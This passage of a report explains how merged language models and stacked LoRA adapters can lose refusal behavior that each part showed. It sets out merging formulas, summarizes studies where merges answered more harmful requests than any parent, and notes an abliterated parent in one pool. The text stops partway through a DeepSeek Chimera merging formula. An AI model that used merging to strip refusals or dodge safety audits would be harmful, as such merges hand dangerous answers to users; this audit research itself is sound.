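# Model merging and stacked LoRA adapters as sources of unaudited model behavior

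## How models and adapters are combined, and what an audit covers

Model merging makes a new language model by doing arithmetic on the weights of existing ones, with no further training. Adapter stacking loads two or more small add-on files onto one model at the same time. Both are quick and need little compute, and hobbyists, companies and research groups use them to get several skills into one system. The combined model may be untested even if each of its parts has passed a safety test.

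### Weights, fine-tuning and safety training

The weights of a language model are the numbers, often billions of them, that it uses to predict the next word of a text. Training sets their values. Developers who want a model that is better at, say, medical questions usually start from an existing model, called the base model, and continue training it on medical text. This further training, called fine-tuning, shifts the weights a little.

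Safety training is mostly further training, on examples of declining dangerous requests and often on ratings of the model's answers, until the model usually refuses to explain things like how to make a nerve agent. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and algebra, not in a separate safety module, so an operation that changes those weights can change it too.

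### The merging formula

Write $W_0$ for the base model's weights and $W_i$ for the weights of the $i$-th fine-tuned model. The task vector of that model is the difference $\Delta W_i = W_i - W_0$, a list (as long as the model itself) of how far fine-tuning moved each weight. Merging adds several of these differences back onto the base:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_0 + \sum_i c_i \, \Delta W_i$$

The number $c_i$ is the merging coefficient of model $i$. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.60 in the first fine-tuned model and 0.46 in the second. The task vectors have 0.10 and −0.04 in that position, and with both coefficients at 0.5 the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.53. Applying this sum to every weight in the model is called Task Arithmetic. *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general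 form in which each task vector is transformed before the sum. Most of the named methods differ in that transformation or in the choice of coefficients.

The simplest merging method is a model soup, which averages the complete weights of several fine-tuned models. This is equivalent to giving each of $n$ task vectors the coefficient $1/n$. A "greedy" soup adds models one at a time and keeps each only if it raises the validation score.

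Ken Shoemake introduced SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) in 1985 to animate rotating objects smoothly. In model merging, it mixes two models along an arc instead of a straight line. For two perpendicular vectors of length 1, the straight-line midpoint has length 0.71, while the SLERP midpoint has length 1.

TIES handles task vectors that change the same weight in opposite directions. In each layer, it keeps only the largest entries of each task vector (the top 10%, say) and sets the others to zero. For each weight, it then finds the dominant sign across the models, drops the entries with the other sign, and combines the rest.

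DARE sets a randomly chosen share of each task vector's entries to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. If it drops 90% of the entries, for example, it multiplies the remaining ones by ten. Two people who run DARE on the same parents with different random seeds get different models, which matters for testing.

TIES and DARE alter a parent's task vector before merging it, so the merged model contains only part of the change that was tested in the parent.

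None of this works on arbitrary models. The parents have to be fine-tuned versions of one base model, as *Model Merging* (2026) puts it, and its own experiments use 27 descendants of Mistral-7B. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give the reason. Two networks with separate training histories can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, and averaging them position by position then mixes unrelated features. Descendants of one base keep the order they inherited, and they also stay close to each other. The closeness gives a guarantee of sorts:

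$$\mathcal{L}\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) \;\le\; \tfrac{L}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights of the two parents, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss (a score of how badly a model does), and $L$ measures how sharply the loss can curve. If the parents' weights are close together, the averaged model's loss is at most slightly higher than the mean of the parents' losses.

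This bound is useful but narrow, because it covers only what the loss measures. A bound on an algebra loss, for example, covers only algebra. To cover refusals, we would need to define a loss for them and know how sharply it curves, and refusal behavior could well flip over a short distance.

### How often a merge beats its base

People merge models mainly because it takes little compute. Merging requires no training run, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than one of its parents, whereas an ensemble has to run every parent and combine their answers. Song and Zheng add that merged models have reached the top of public leaderboards, and that the MergeKit toolkit lets people merge models without much knowledge of the algorithms.

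Many demonstrations of merging use parents with clearly distinct jobs, such as one for mathematics and another for medicine. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested whether merging produces a better model when other people had trained the parents for their own purposes. They took four base models with 3 to 8 billion weights, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. For each, they picked 12 public fine-tuned versions from Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models. They merged random subsets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 of these versions, with 15 subsets of each size, and then all 12 together. They scored every merged model on 16 standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

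The table gives their averages over the four bases for three of the methods. Each cell shows the share of models that beat their base, then the mean change in accuracy in percentage points. Iso-C, a newer method, adds the task vectors and then gives every direction of the summed change the same strength.

| Models merged | Task Arithmetic | TIES | Iso-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single fine-tune) | 25%, −1.11 | 25%, −1.11 | 25%, −1.11 |
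| 2 | 49%, −0.02 | 78%, +0.11 | 33%, −0.47 |
| 4 | 88%, +0.50 | 85%, +0.14 | 30%, −1.23 |
| 6 | 100%, +0.74 | 87%, +0.18 | 12%, −1.97 |
| 12 | 100%, +1.02 | 75%, +0.13 | 0%, −5.36 |

Three out of four single fine-tunes did worse than their base model on these general tests. Merging two fine-tunes with Task Arithmetic beat the base model about half the time. With six or more parents, every merge beat the base model's 55.3% accuracy, by about one percentage point. The more elaborate methods did not help, and Iso-C got steadily worse as parents were added.

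The row for 12 parents comes from a single merge per base, so "100%" there means four models. The random subsets in the other rows overlap heavily because they all come from the same pool of 12. The paper also gives every coefficient as 1 but describes Task Arithmetic as effectively averaging the task vectors. Both can be true only if the merging software rescales the coefficients to add up to one, which it presumably does. Without rescaling, the merge would add 12 full task vectors, which gives a very different model from averaging them. The paper's comparison with the best single fine-tune is hard to use because, for one Qwen model, it shows 75% of the 12 fine-tunes beating the best of the 12, which is impossible.

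For both Llama bases, the parent models include an "abliterated" model, meaning one whose maker edited the weights to remove its refusals. The merge of all 12 parents therefore includes it, and on both bases that merge counts as a success, scoring 0.89 and 1.56 points above the base model. The smaller Llama's parents also include a model fine-tuned for safety, so its merge combines two parents modified in opposite directions. The study doesn't show how the merged models respond to harmful requests, because none of its 16 benchmarks tests refusals and the experimenters ran them without the chat formatting that users would normally encounter. That is reasonable for a study of accuracy, and Hitit and colleagues themselves warn that careless merging can amplify undesirable behavior. Experimenters who measured refusals directly have found that ordinary merging can change them.

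### LoRA adapters and stacking

Fine-tuning every weight of a model yields a file as large as the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids this by leaving the base weights alone and learning a compact change to some of the weight matrices. For one matrix the change is

$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B A$$

where $B$ is a tall, narrow matrix with $r$ columns, $A$ is a short, wide one with $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ is a scaling number that the person training the adapter picks. The number $r$ is the rank. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-16 adapter for it needs 131,072, less than 1% as many. So adapters are small enough to publish, swap and collect by the dozen, and the software for this is mature. With PEFT, a Hugging Face library, enabling LoRA takes two additional commands, as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) shows, and widely used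 serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang can run models with adapters attached.

An adapter is a task vector in compressed form, so stacking follows the merging formula: the changes add up, each with its own coefficient. A 2×2 example shows what happens. Let $\alpha = r = 1$. The first adapter has $B = (1, 2)$, written as a column, and $A = (0.1, 0)$, written as a row. The second has $B = (1, 0)$ and $A = (0, 0.3)$. Then

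$$\Delta W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Delta W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Delta W_1 + \Delta W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each adapter alone has rank 1, so it can only change the output along a single line, in the direction (1, 2) for the first adapter and (1, 0) for the second. Their sum has rank 2 (its determinant is −0.06, not zero), so it can change the output in any direction in the plane, including directions that neither adapter can produce alone.

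Within one matrix, the two adapters' effects add. For the input (1, 1), the first adapter contributes (0.1, 0.2), the second (0.3, 0), and the stack (0.4, 0.2). But a neural network follows its matrix multiplications with nonlinear steps. Suppose the base model contributes nothing here, and the next unit outputs the amount by which the first number exceeds 0.35, or 0 if it doesn't. Either adapter alone gives an output of 0, because 0.1 and 0.3 are both below 0.35. Together they give 0.4, so the unit outputs 0.05. Testing each adapter separately on this input would have shown no output from that unit. The example shows only that such an interaction is possible, and how often it happens with real adapters has to be measured.

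The coefficients matter here as well. Halve the second adapter's, and the stack delivers 0.25, below the threshold.

### The scale of the practice

Hugging Face hosted 2.96 million public model repositories by August 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Most of them are derivatives of a few families or see little use, and 85.6% have been downloaded fewer than 200 times. Qwen alone has 151,448 derivatives, counting every kind of descendant, and Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's report, says 180 to 210 more are added each day.

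In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analyzed 1.86 million models and found merges considerably rarer than fine-tunes, adapters or quantized copies (lower-precision versions that run on smaller machines). They could count only the relationships between models that uploaders had declared, so their figures omit undeclared merges. Still, Chen and colleagues reported in October 2026 that one popular base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had more than 160 merged derivatives.

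The released models of the *Darwin Family* (2026), which were produced by an automated search over ways of merging, had more than 96,000 downloads by late April 2026, though downloads are a poor proxy for users. Only about a third of those downloads were of the official files. The rest were of converted copies that other people had uploaded, so many of the people using these models were running a conversion of a merge of fine-tunes, several steps away from any model whose developer had done safety training. Long chains of derivation are not rare in general. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of Hugging Face downloads go to models with two or more rounds of derivation behind them.

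Adapters are far more common than merges. Most generative models on Hugging Face rely on them, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025). Stacking is harder to count because it happens on a user's machine or inside a company's service and leaves no public file. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the few direct measurements, using 68,195 processing records from 24 days in late 2024 at Alibaba's commercial image-generation service. Of these records, 22.3% included at least one adapter and 1.6% included more than one, with a maximum of six. So about one in 14 requests that used adapters stacked them. These are image models, and the share for language models may differ considerably. Each record also lists a scale for every adapter, which is equivalent to a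 merging coefficient. Because the scale can change between requests, the same two files can produce different models.

### Component audits and combined-model audits

In this report, an audit is a set of tests on a model's behavior. The auditor sends the model harmful requests and records the refusal rate (the share it declines) or the harmful response rate (the share it answers harmfully). The auditor may also look for triggers, which are inputs that cause behavior the model doesn't otherwise show. A component audit tests each model or adapter alone, before merging or stacking. A combined-model audit tests the merged or stacked model.

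An audit result applies only to the exact weights tested. An audit of a 50/50 merge is, strictly speaking, not evidence about a 60/40 merge of the same parents, though the two are probably similar. A combined-model audit also cannot prove that a model is safe, because it covers only the inputs the auditor tried. Its advantage is that it examines the model people will use.

Component audits can be reused: once an adapter's test results are published, everyone who downloads it can benefit. In practice, the results may not be carried over to derivative models. The natural place for them is the model card, the document that accompanies a model on Hugging Face, and Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives have cards that contain the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

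In Hitit and colleagues' study, the pool for one base model contains 12 fine-tunes. Auditing each one separately takes 12 rounds of testing, but they allow 4,083 different combinations of two or more, before anyone chooses a method or a coefficient. The 874 adapters in the Alibaba records allow 381,501 pairs, though not all are usable, since many adapters belong to different base models. No one is going to test them all, and a service that picks adapters for each request may put together a combination that no one listed in advance.

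There are far fewer combinations to test if one counts only those people use. Among the 274 adapters that appear at least ten times in the Alibaba records, only 68 pairs occur together three times or more. In 85.8% of the requests that use several adapters, every pair is among those 68. An auditor with access to the logs could plausibly test most of the combinations that service runs, but an outsider who publishes a single adapter has no list of the pairs to test.

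Chen and colleagues call for rigorous audits both before and after merging. This is the cautious approach, but it is a lot of work for anyone who makes hundreds of combinations. The alternative is to find conditions under which auditing the components makes it unnecessary to audit the combined model. That would require a quantity that an auditor can measure on the parts and that reliably limits the harmful response rate of the whole. It is not enough for each part to pass its own test. In the 2×2 example, both adapters pass, but the stack still switches on a unit that neither adapter switches on by itself.

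## What ordinary merging does to refusals and harm recognition

Most people who merge models want a more capable model and don't deliberately change its refusals. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) measured how merging affects refusals, which nobody had done before as far as they knew. The models they tested are now old, but their experiment is simple enough to show how merging can lose safety behavior.

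### A safe assistant merged with a less safe expert

The experiments used two pairs of models, each with an assistant and an expert. The first paired Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general chat model, with MAmmoTH-2, a science and mathematics model of the same size. The second paired Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct with OpenBioLLM, a biomedical model. Each model answered 1,733 unsafe prompts from the public BeaverTails collection, and Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, judged whether each answer was safe. The alignment score is the percentage of safe answers, and the harmful response rate is 100 minus that score.

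Mistral scored 91.5 and MAmmoTH 64.8. Llama scored 97.9 and OpenBioLLM 48.3, so OpenBioLLM gave harmful answers to more than half of the unsafe prompts. A component audit would have flagged OpenBioLLM before merging.

Hammoud and colleagues put the assistant in the place of the base model. Each pair then has a single task vector, expert minus assistant, and before any trimming the merge is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{assistant}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{expert}} - \theta_{\text{assistant}}) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{assistant}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{expert}}$$

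Raising the merging coefficient $\lambda$ adds more of the expert model's scientific knowledge, but it also removes the same fraction of whatever the assistant learned and the expert did not, including refusals.

The choice of $\lambda$ matters a lot, and they compared three ways of making it. One was a grid search. For TIES, they tried three coefficients with three levels of trimming, nine merges in all, and kept the merge that was most accurate in the expert's field. Another was EvoMM, an existing evolutionary search that draws a few random settings, scores the merge each one produces, draws the next few near the best, and repeats, in this case for 100 steps. The score was how well the merged model predicted the reference answers to up to 1,000 questions in the expert's field. The expert model had written both the questions and the answers.

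The last method, their own proposal, added harmful questions to the same search. An uncensored model wrote the questions, the parent models answered them, and Llama Guard 2 identified the refusals. One randomly chosen refusal per question served as the reference answer. A candidate merge scored well only if it predicted both the refusals and the expert answers, with a weight of 0.3 on the expert part.

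The table shows results for two merging methods. DARE-TIES, which adds DARE's random dropping to TIES, scored within one point of TIES on alignment in every row.

| Method and tuning | Mistral + MAmmoTH: alignment | Science accuracy | Llama + OpenBioLLM: alignment | Biology accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, unmerged | 91.5 | 49.6 | 97.9 | 68.9 |
| Expert, unmerged | 64.8 | 53.1 | 48.3 | 71.8 |
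| TIES, grid search | 72.7 | 53.7 | 89.3 | 74.1 |
| TIES, expert data only | 61.6 | 52.0 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| TIES, expert and safety data | 78.1 | 54.2 | 96.0 | 73.6 |
| SLERP, grid search | 75.1 | 53.7 | 82.3 | 74.1 |
| SLERP, expert data only | 71.9 | 52.9 | 86.0 | 74.2 |
| SLERP, expert and safety data | 77.6 | 54.0 | 90.7 | 74.2 |

Of the 22 two-parent merges that Hammoud and colleagues scored, 20 fall between their parents on alignment. These merges inherit some of the expert parent's weaker alignment along with its scientific knowledge, and someone who had read both parents' scores would have expected roughly this result.

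How much of the assistant's safety behavior carries over is much harder to predict. With TIES and grid search for both pairs, the Mistral merge's safety score is 30% of the way up from the expert's to the assistant's, while the Llama merge's is 83% of the way up. The Llama parents' scores are 50 points apart, so a merge that scores between them could answer anywhere from half of all harmful prompts to almost none. Both merges beat both of their parents on accuracy, so someone choosing by that benchmark would have preferred the merges.

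### Merges that score below every parent

The two exceptions are the Mistral merges with coefficients tuned on expert data alone, which scored 61.6 under TIES and 60.6 under DARE-TIES, compared with 64.8 for the less safe parent. With 1,733 prompts, the sampling error on each score is a little over one point, so these two cases are only suggestive. Merging three models gave a much larger gap. Mistral (91.6 in that run), WizardMath (80.0) and MAmmoTH (65.0) produced merges that scored 49.1 and 48.3 when only expert data guided the tuning. The safer of these merges had a harmful response rate of about 51%, compared with 8%, 20% and 35% for its parents.

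Hammoud and colleagues tested a merge of seven Mistral-type models that a user had made with DARE and uploaded to Hugging Face, where it had more than 3,000 downloads by June 2024. The merge scored 53.0, lower than any of its parents. Three of them scored above 90, and the worst scored 61.8.

They don't explain these cases, but the cases aren't surprising. Nothing in the merging formula makes refusals change steadily as the weights move from one parent to another, and with trimming, the merged weights don't even lie on the line between the parents.

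Some of the damage in the two-model case may come from poor tuning data. When Hammoud and colleagues replaced the self-written biology questions with real ones from the validation sets of public benchmarks, tuning on expert data alone gave the Llama merge an alignment score of 89.7 instead of 79.8, which is as good as the grid search. Adding safety data to the real questions raised the score further, to 96.2.

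The safety-aware tuning works, at least on this test, and takes only about 45 minutes on four data-center GPUs for each merge. It also acts as a small audit of the combined model, because the search tests every candidate on harmful questions before choosing one. It can only keep refusals that some parent already has, since the procedure discards any question that no parent refuses. Hammoud and colleagues did not measure whether the tuned merges also refuse harmless requests, and the multiple-choice questions in their accuracy tests would probably not show it.

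### Later tests on other models

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated the basic experiment in *LED-Merging* while developing a merging method that protects refusals. They also tested ordinary merging methods for comparison. They merged assistants with mathematics and code models from three families and measured the harmful response rate on HarmBench, a standard set of roughly 400 harmful requests.

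| Models merged | Parents | Task Arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B: assistant + math | 21.5%, 42.0% | 26.5% | 35.75% |
| Llama-3-8B: assistant + code | 21.5%, 61.25% | 38.0% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3-8B: all three | 21.5%, 42.0%, 61.25% | 32.0% | 41.25% |
| Mistral-7B: assistant + math | 54.75%, 46.0% | 55.75% | 62.0% |
| Llama-2-13B: assistant + math | 28.25%, 45.75% | 31.75% | 39.5% |
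| Llama-2-13B: assistant + code | 28.25%, 15.5% | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama-2-13B: all three | 28.25%, 45.75%, 15.5% | 35.0% | 38.25% |

The Llama-3 rows confirm inheritance, but the Mistral row and one of the 13B rows do not, because their merges answered more harmful requests than either parent. For Task Arithmetic on Mistral, the excess is a single point, which is within the noise. The code model in the 13B family has the lowest harmful response rate of the three, 15.5%, but it also passed only 23% of a set of basic programming problems. Its merge with the assistant passed 33%, more than either parent, and answered 37% of the harmful requests.

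The code model may have looked safe partly because it was bad at answering anything, and the merge may have restored its competence without adding any refusals. Ma and colleagues similarly note that a merged model that can no longer follow instructions gets a good safety score for the wrong reason. In component audits, too, a low harmful response rate can come from refusal or from incompetence, and only refusal has any chance of protecting the merged model.

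In some settings, merging does not visibly weaken refusals. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), which is mainly about attacks, pairwise merges of five models fine-tuned from aligned bases kept near-zero harmful response rates on plain harmful requests.

People also merge an instruction-tuned model back toward its base for reasons unrelated to safety. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports results for such merges of Google's Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with the base model's share of the weights varying across nearly the full range. Scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell as that share grew and settled around the base model's level. Scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, barely moved, as one would expect, since refusal training had hidden that knowledge without removing it.

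The paper argues from this that merging with a base model adds no new risk, because the base model is already public and any such merge is "inherently at least as safe". The point about the base model being public is reasonable, but the safety claim is an assumption. The three-model merges above fell some 16 points below their worst parent, which is a reason not to rely on that assumption for merges in general. A merge could also lose the assistant's refusals but keep its ability to follow instructions, which the base model does poorly.

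*MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the largest public benchmark for merging, tests refusals on HarmBench and other datasets, but its published results don't report them separately. It built specialists in five fields, including safety, from Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights, and merged all five with eight methods. On the 8B and 9B base models, the better methods kept over 90% of the specialists' performance. That figure is an average over the five fields, so a merge that kept everything in four fields and only half of its safety performance would also score 90%.

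### Merging two safety fine-tunes

In all of these cases at least one parent was weak on safety. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) studied a merge in which both parents had safety training, but of different kinds. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model from Google with about one billion weights. One copy learned to grade medical prompts from 0 to 3 by how harmful they are, using the CARES dataset. The other learned to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get around a model's refusals, using 262,000 examples from the WildJailbreak dataset.

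They merged the two with coefficients of 0.5 each and measured accuracy at grading harm, the share of jailbreaks refused, and the share of harmless requests answered. They later retrained the refusal model on only 9,000 examples, the same number used for the grading model, and merged again. The table gives the results of both runs in percent.

| Model | Grading | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless answered | Grading (matched data) | Jailbreaks refused (matched) | Harmless answered (matched) |
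|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 | same | same | same |
| Grading fine-tune | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 | same | same | same |
| Refusal fine-tune | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 | 0.4 | 77.0 | 69.1 |
| Linear merge | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 | 10.5 | 58.8 | 81.9 |
| SLERP merge | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 | 10.5 | 58.8 | 81.9 |
| TIES merge | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 | 0.4 | 69.2 | 79.1 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 | 20.0 | 29.2 | 92.4 |

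In the main run, the merged models refused 81% to 85% of jailbreaks, close to the refusal parent's 88%. Their grading accuracy was 12.9% at best, down from 77.0%. An auditor who tested only refusals would have rated these models well, but a moderation service could no longer have used them to sort medical prompts by severity. The merged models also refused 19% to 27% of harmless requests.

Random guessing among four grades would give about 25% accuracy, but the untouched base model gets 0.3%, which is too low to come from misjudging harm. Presumably it mostly fails to produce a grade, either because it refuses or because it answers in some other form. The test therefore measures both whether a model can still tell how harmful a prompt is and whether it still responds with a grade. The paper's title refers to refusal overwriting recognition, but the numbers fit equally well with a merged model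 that recognizes harm and then refuses when it should grade. The difference matters a great deal to anyone trying to repair the merge, though not to someone who just needs the grades.

### Why the smaller task vector loses

The task vectors of the two fine-tunes were nearly perpendicular, so they did not cancel out by pushing the weights in opposite directions. Their cosine similarity was 0.011, where 1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular and −1 means they point in opposite ways. They differed in length. Across layers, the norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) ranged from 0.84 to 1.41 for the refusal vector and from 0.20 to 0.35 for the grading vector, which makes the refusal vector four to five times as long. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this partly to the training data, since the refusal model went through about 29 times as many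 updates.

Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, worked out what this does to a sum. If two perpendicular task vectors have lengths in the ratio $r$, the cosine between their sum and each of them is

$$\cos(\tau_{\text{sum}}, \tau_{\text{long}}) = \frac{r}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}, \qquad \cos(\tau_{\text{sum}}, \tau_{\text{short}}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

For $r = 4.5$ these are 0.98 and 0.22, so the merged change points in almost the same direction as the refusal vector. Equal coefficients give the two parents equal influence only when their task vectors are about equally long.

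TIES makes the imbalance worse, and a single weight is enough to see how. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, give the exact rules. Suppose refusal training moved some weight by +0.010 and grading training moved it by −0.002. (Real entries are mostly far smaller. The ratio is what matters.)

1. Trimming comes first. Each vector has its own cutoff, so −0.002 competes only with other grading entries. Say both survive.
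2. The sign election adds the surviving entries: 0.010 − 0.002 = +0.008. The sum is positive, so plus wins.
3. The merge therefore drops −0.002 and averages what remains, which is +0.010 alone.

A plain average of the refusal model's +0.010 and the grading model's −0.002 would have given +0.004, which still reflects the grading update. TIES discards the grading update because the signs conflict, so the merged weight moves by +0.010, as it did in the refusal model. If the grading update had been +0.002, TIES would have averaged the two to +0.006.

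The actual merges kept the refusal model's sign in 73.5% of the sign conflicts. Choudhary and colleagues add that trimming also favors the larger vector, but it shouldn't under the rules Yadav and colleagues state, because each vector has its own cutoff.

Sign election alone does not look like enough to take accuracy from 77% to 0.6%. The vectors are nearly perpendicular, so their signs should conflict at roughly half of the positions. If TIES trimmed nothing, refusal would win 73.5% of those conflicts and delete about 37% of the grading entries, which would tend to be the small ones. If TIES kept the top 20% of each vector, and the kept positions were unrelated, sign election would delete only about 7% of the grading entries that survived trimming. The full strength of the winning refusal entries may matter more, since an average would halve them. The TIES merge answers 74.3% of harmless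 requests and the refusal parent answers 73.8%, so the merge behaves much like that parent on the two refusal measures.

The plain average is harder to explain this way, because it contains exactly half of the grading vector. An easy experiment, missing from the published results, would be to add half of that vector to the base model alone and test whether the resulting model still grades prompts. If it does, the refusal vector must be interfering with grading in the merge. If it doesn't, the grading skill would have disappeared in a merge with any partner at a coefficient of 0.5.

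SLERP and the linear merge give almost identical results in the table because they are almost the same operation here, so the four methods are effectively three. Fine-tuning had changed the model so little that the cosine between full weight vectors exceeded 0.99987 in every layer. Above 0.9995, the merging software treats the two vectors as parallel and uses linear interpolation instead.

### The rerun with matched data

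If vector length decides the outcome of a merge, shortening the refusal vector should preserve grading. Retraining on 9,000 examples removed most of the large refusal updates, cutting the share of entries above 0.002 from 0.10% to 0.002%. But grading did not recover, staying at 10.5% under the linear merge and SLERP and at 0.4% under TIES, and refusal of jailbreaks dropped to between 59% and 69%.

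Under DARE-TIES the result reversed. Grading accuracy rose to 20.0%, the best of any merge, and refusal of jailbreaks fell to 29.2%. Choudhary and colleagues treat this as causal support for the magnitude explanation, since changing the lengths changed which update dominated. But the merge also behaves almost exactly like the base model, which refuses 28.7% of jailbreaks and answers 92.9% of harmless requests, compared with 92.4% for the merge. Random dropping may have erased a refusal update that had become too weak to survive it, and the 20.0% grading accuracy is still below chance. DARE also depends on a random seed, and the table reports one run.

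The rerun weakens the claim that length alone explains the collapse but does not clearly refute it. Choudhary and colleagues report how the largest entries shrank but not the new layer norms, so a gap of two or three times may have remained. They also point out that the retrained model was weaker at refusing before merging, at 77.0% against 88.0%, so the length of the vector and the strength of the skill changed together. A test that separates the two, which they leave to future work, would keep the full-data models and rescale one vector to the length of the other before merging.

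Yoshida and colleagues did something similar with image classifiers. They fine-tuned eight copies of an image model, each for a different task, and raised the learning rate for one of them tenfold, which made its task vector five to seven times longer. Merging with TIES kept 82.0% of the separate models' accuracy when all eight were trained alike, but only 66.4% when one vector was oversized. They then shrank the long vector to the average length of the others and briefly trained the shrunken model to copy its earlier predictions, which restored what it had lost. After that, TIES kept 81.0%.

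That is good evidence that the length of task vectors matters, at least for image classification. *Task Alignment* (2026) supports this for a wider range of vision tasks. It reports that the average task vector is biased toward the tasks with long vectors, and that merging works best on the tasks whose vectors are short and similar in length.

### Whether weights can predict the collapse

If the magnitude explanation is right, auditors could treat a mismatch in task vector lengths as a warning before a merge, since anyone can compute the lengths in minutes without running the model.

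Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged all 28 pairs of eight fine-tuned versions of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, each trained on one language task. They then tried to predict from the parents how much performance each merge would lose. Four measures computed from the weights, including differences in magnitude, the rate of sign conflict and cosine similarity, showed no significant correlation with the loss under any of five merging methods. A fifth measure, which compares the parents' hidden states (the internal numbers a model computes on the way to its answer) when both read the same text, correlated significantly with the loss for every method except DARE.

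If the hidden states of two parents are a distance $\Delta$ apart, the hidden state of any merged model must be at least $\Delta/2$ from one of them. So when two parents process the same input very differently, no merging method can closely preserve how both of them process it.

This fits the Gemma case fairly well. A mathematics model and a biology model mostly handle different questions, but a grader and a refuser respond to the same prompts, one with a number and the other with an apology. Their hidden states are therefore probably far apart, though nobody has measured them. The geometry doesn't predict which parent's behavior will be lost, but the lengths of the task vectors might, so the two explanations are compatible. The correlations don't rule out a role for length either. With 28 pairs, a moderate effect can easily miss significance, and the magnitude measure came close for two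 of the methods (p-values of 0.085 and 0.098). That measure also gives only one number per pair, so it can't show which parent loses more.

Choudhary and colleagues switched off attention heads, the units that let a model relate one word to another, to find which of the 104 each Gemma model needed. The merged models still relied on 49% to 65% of the heads that the grading model needed, but they couldn't grade. An inspector checking whether those heads were still in use would have been wrongly reassured.

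### Small models, few pairs and fixed coefficients

The evidence for all of this is narrow. Choudhary and colleagues tested one pair of fine-tunes on one model with a billion weights. Hammoud and colleagues and Ma and colleagues merged models from 2023 and 2024, the largest of which has 13 billion weights.

The Gemma merges also used a coefficient of 0.5 throughout. In the Mistral experiment, changing only the tuning data raised the score of a TIES merge of the same two parents from 61.6 to 78.1. Some unequal coefficient might therefore keep both refusal and grading in the Gemma merge as well, but nobody has published a sweep.

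It is unclear whether larger models would keep more of their skills after merging. He et al. found that the best methods kept about 80% of the specialists' performance in pretrained models with 2 to 3 billion weights and over 90% in those with 8 to 9 billion. They attribute the difference to small models having less room for several skills. Cao et al. found the opposite on their hardest task, a yes-or-no question about what a pronoun refers to. After an eight-way linear merge, accuracy fell from 73.2% to 38.0% in a 3-billion-weight Qwen model and from 84.5% to 12.7% in the 14-billion-weight version, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

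## DeepSeek Chimera, a merged model used by the public

Most of the merges described so far have fewer than 15 billion weights and served only as experiments. In April 2025 TNG Technology Consulting, a company in Munich, released DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera (R1T), a merge of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 671 billion weights. Within weeks it was processing billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. TNG built it without further training, and the merge took less than an hour of processor time, according to TNG (2025).

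### Moving experts from one model to another

R1T merges two models built on the base model DeepSeek-V3. R1, from January 2025, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, while V3-0324, from March 2025, answers directly. TNG wanted a model with R1's ability but shorter output.

All three are mixture-of-experts models. An ordinary language model uses every weight to process every token. In these models, 58 of the 61 layers each contain 256 parallel blocks called routed experts, and a small component called a gate selects eight of them for each token. Shared experts in the same layers process every token. As a result, only about 37 billion of the 671 billion weights are active for each token.

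This structure gives a merger more choices than a single coefficient for the whole model. The model's files hold 91,991 tensors, which are blocks of numbers such as one matrix of one expert. Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly of Experts*, treat each tensor separately. With two parents, their rule for tensor $l$ is

$$W_l = \begin{cases} (1-\lambda)\,W_l^{\text{V3-0324}} + \lambda\,W_l^{\text{R1}} & \text{if } l \in S \text{ and } d_l > \delta \\ W_l^{\text{V3-0324}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

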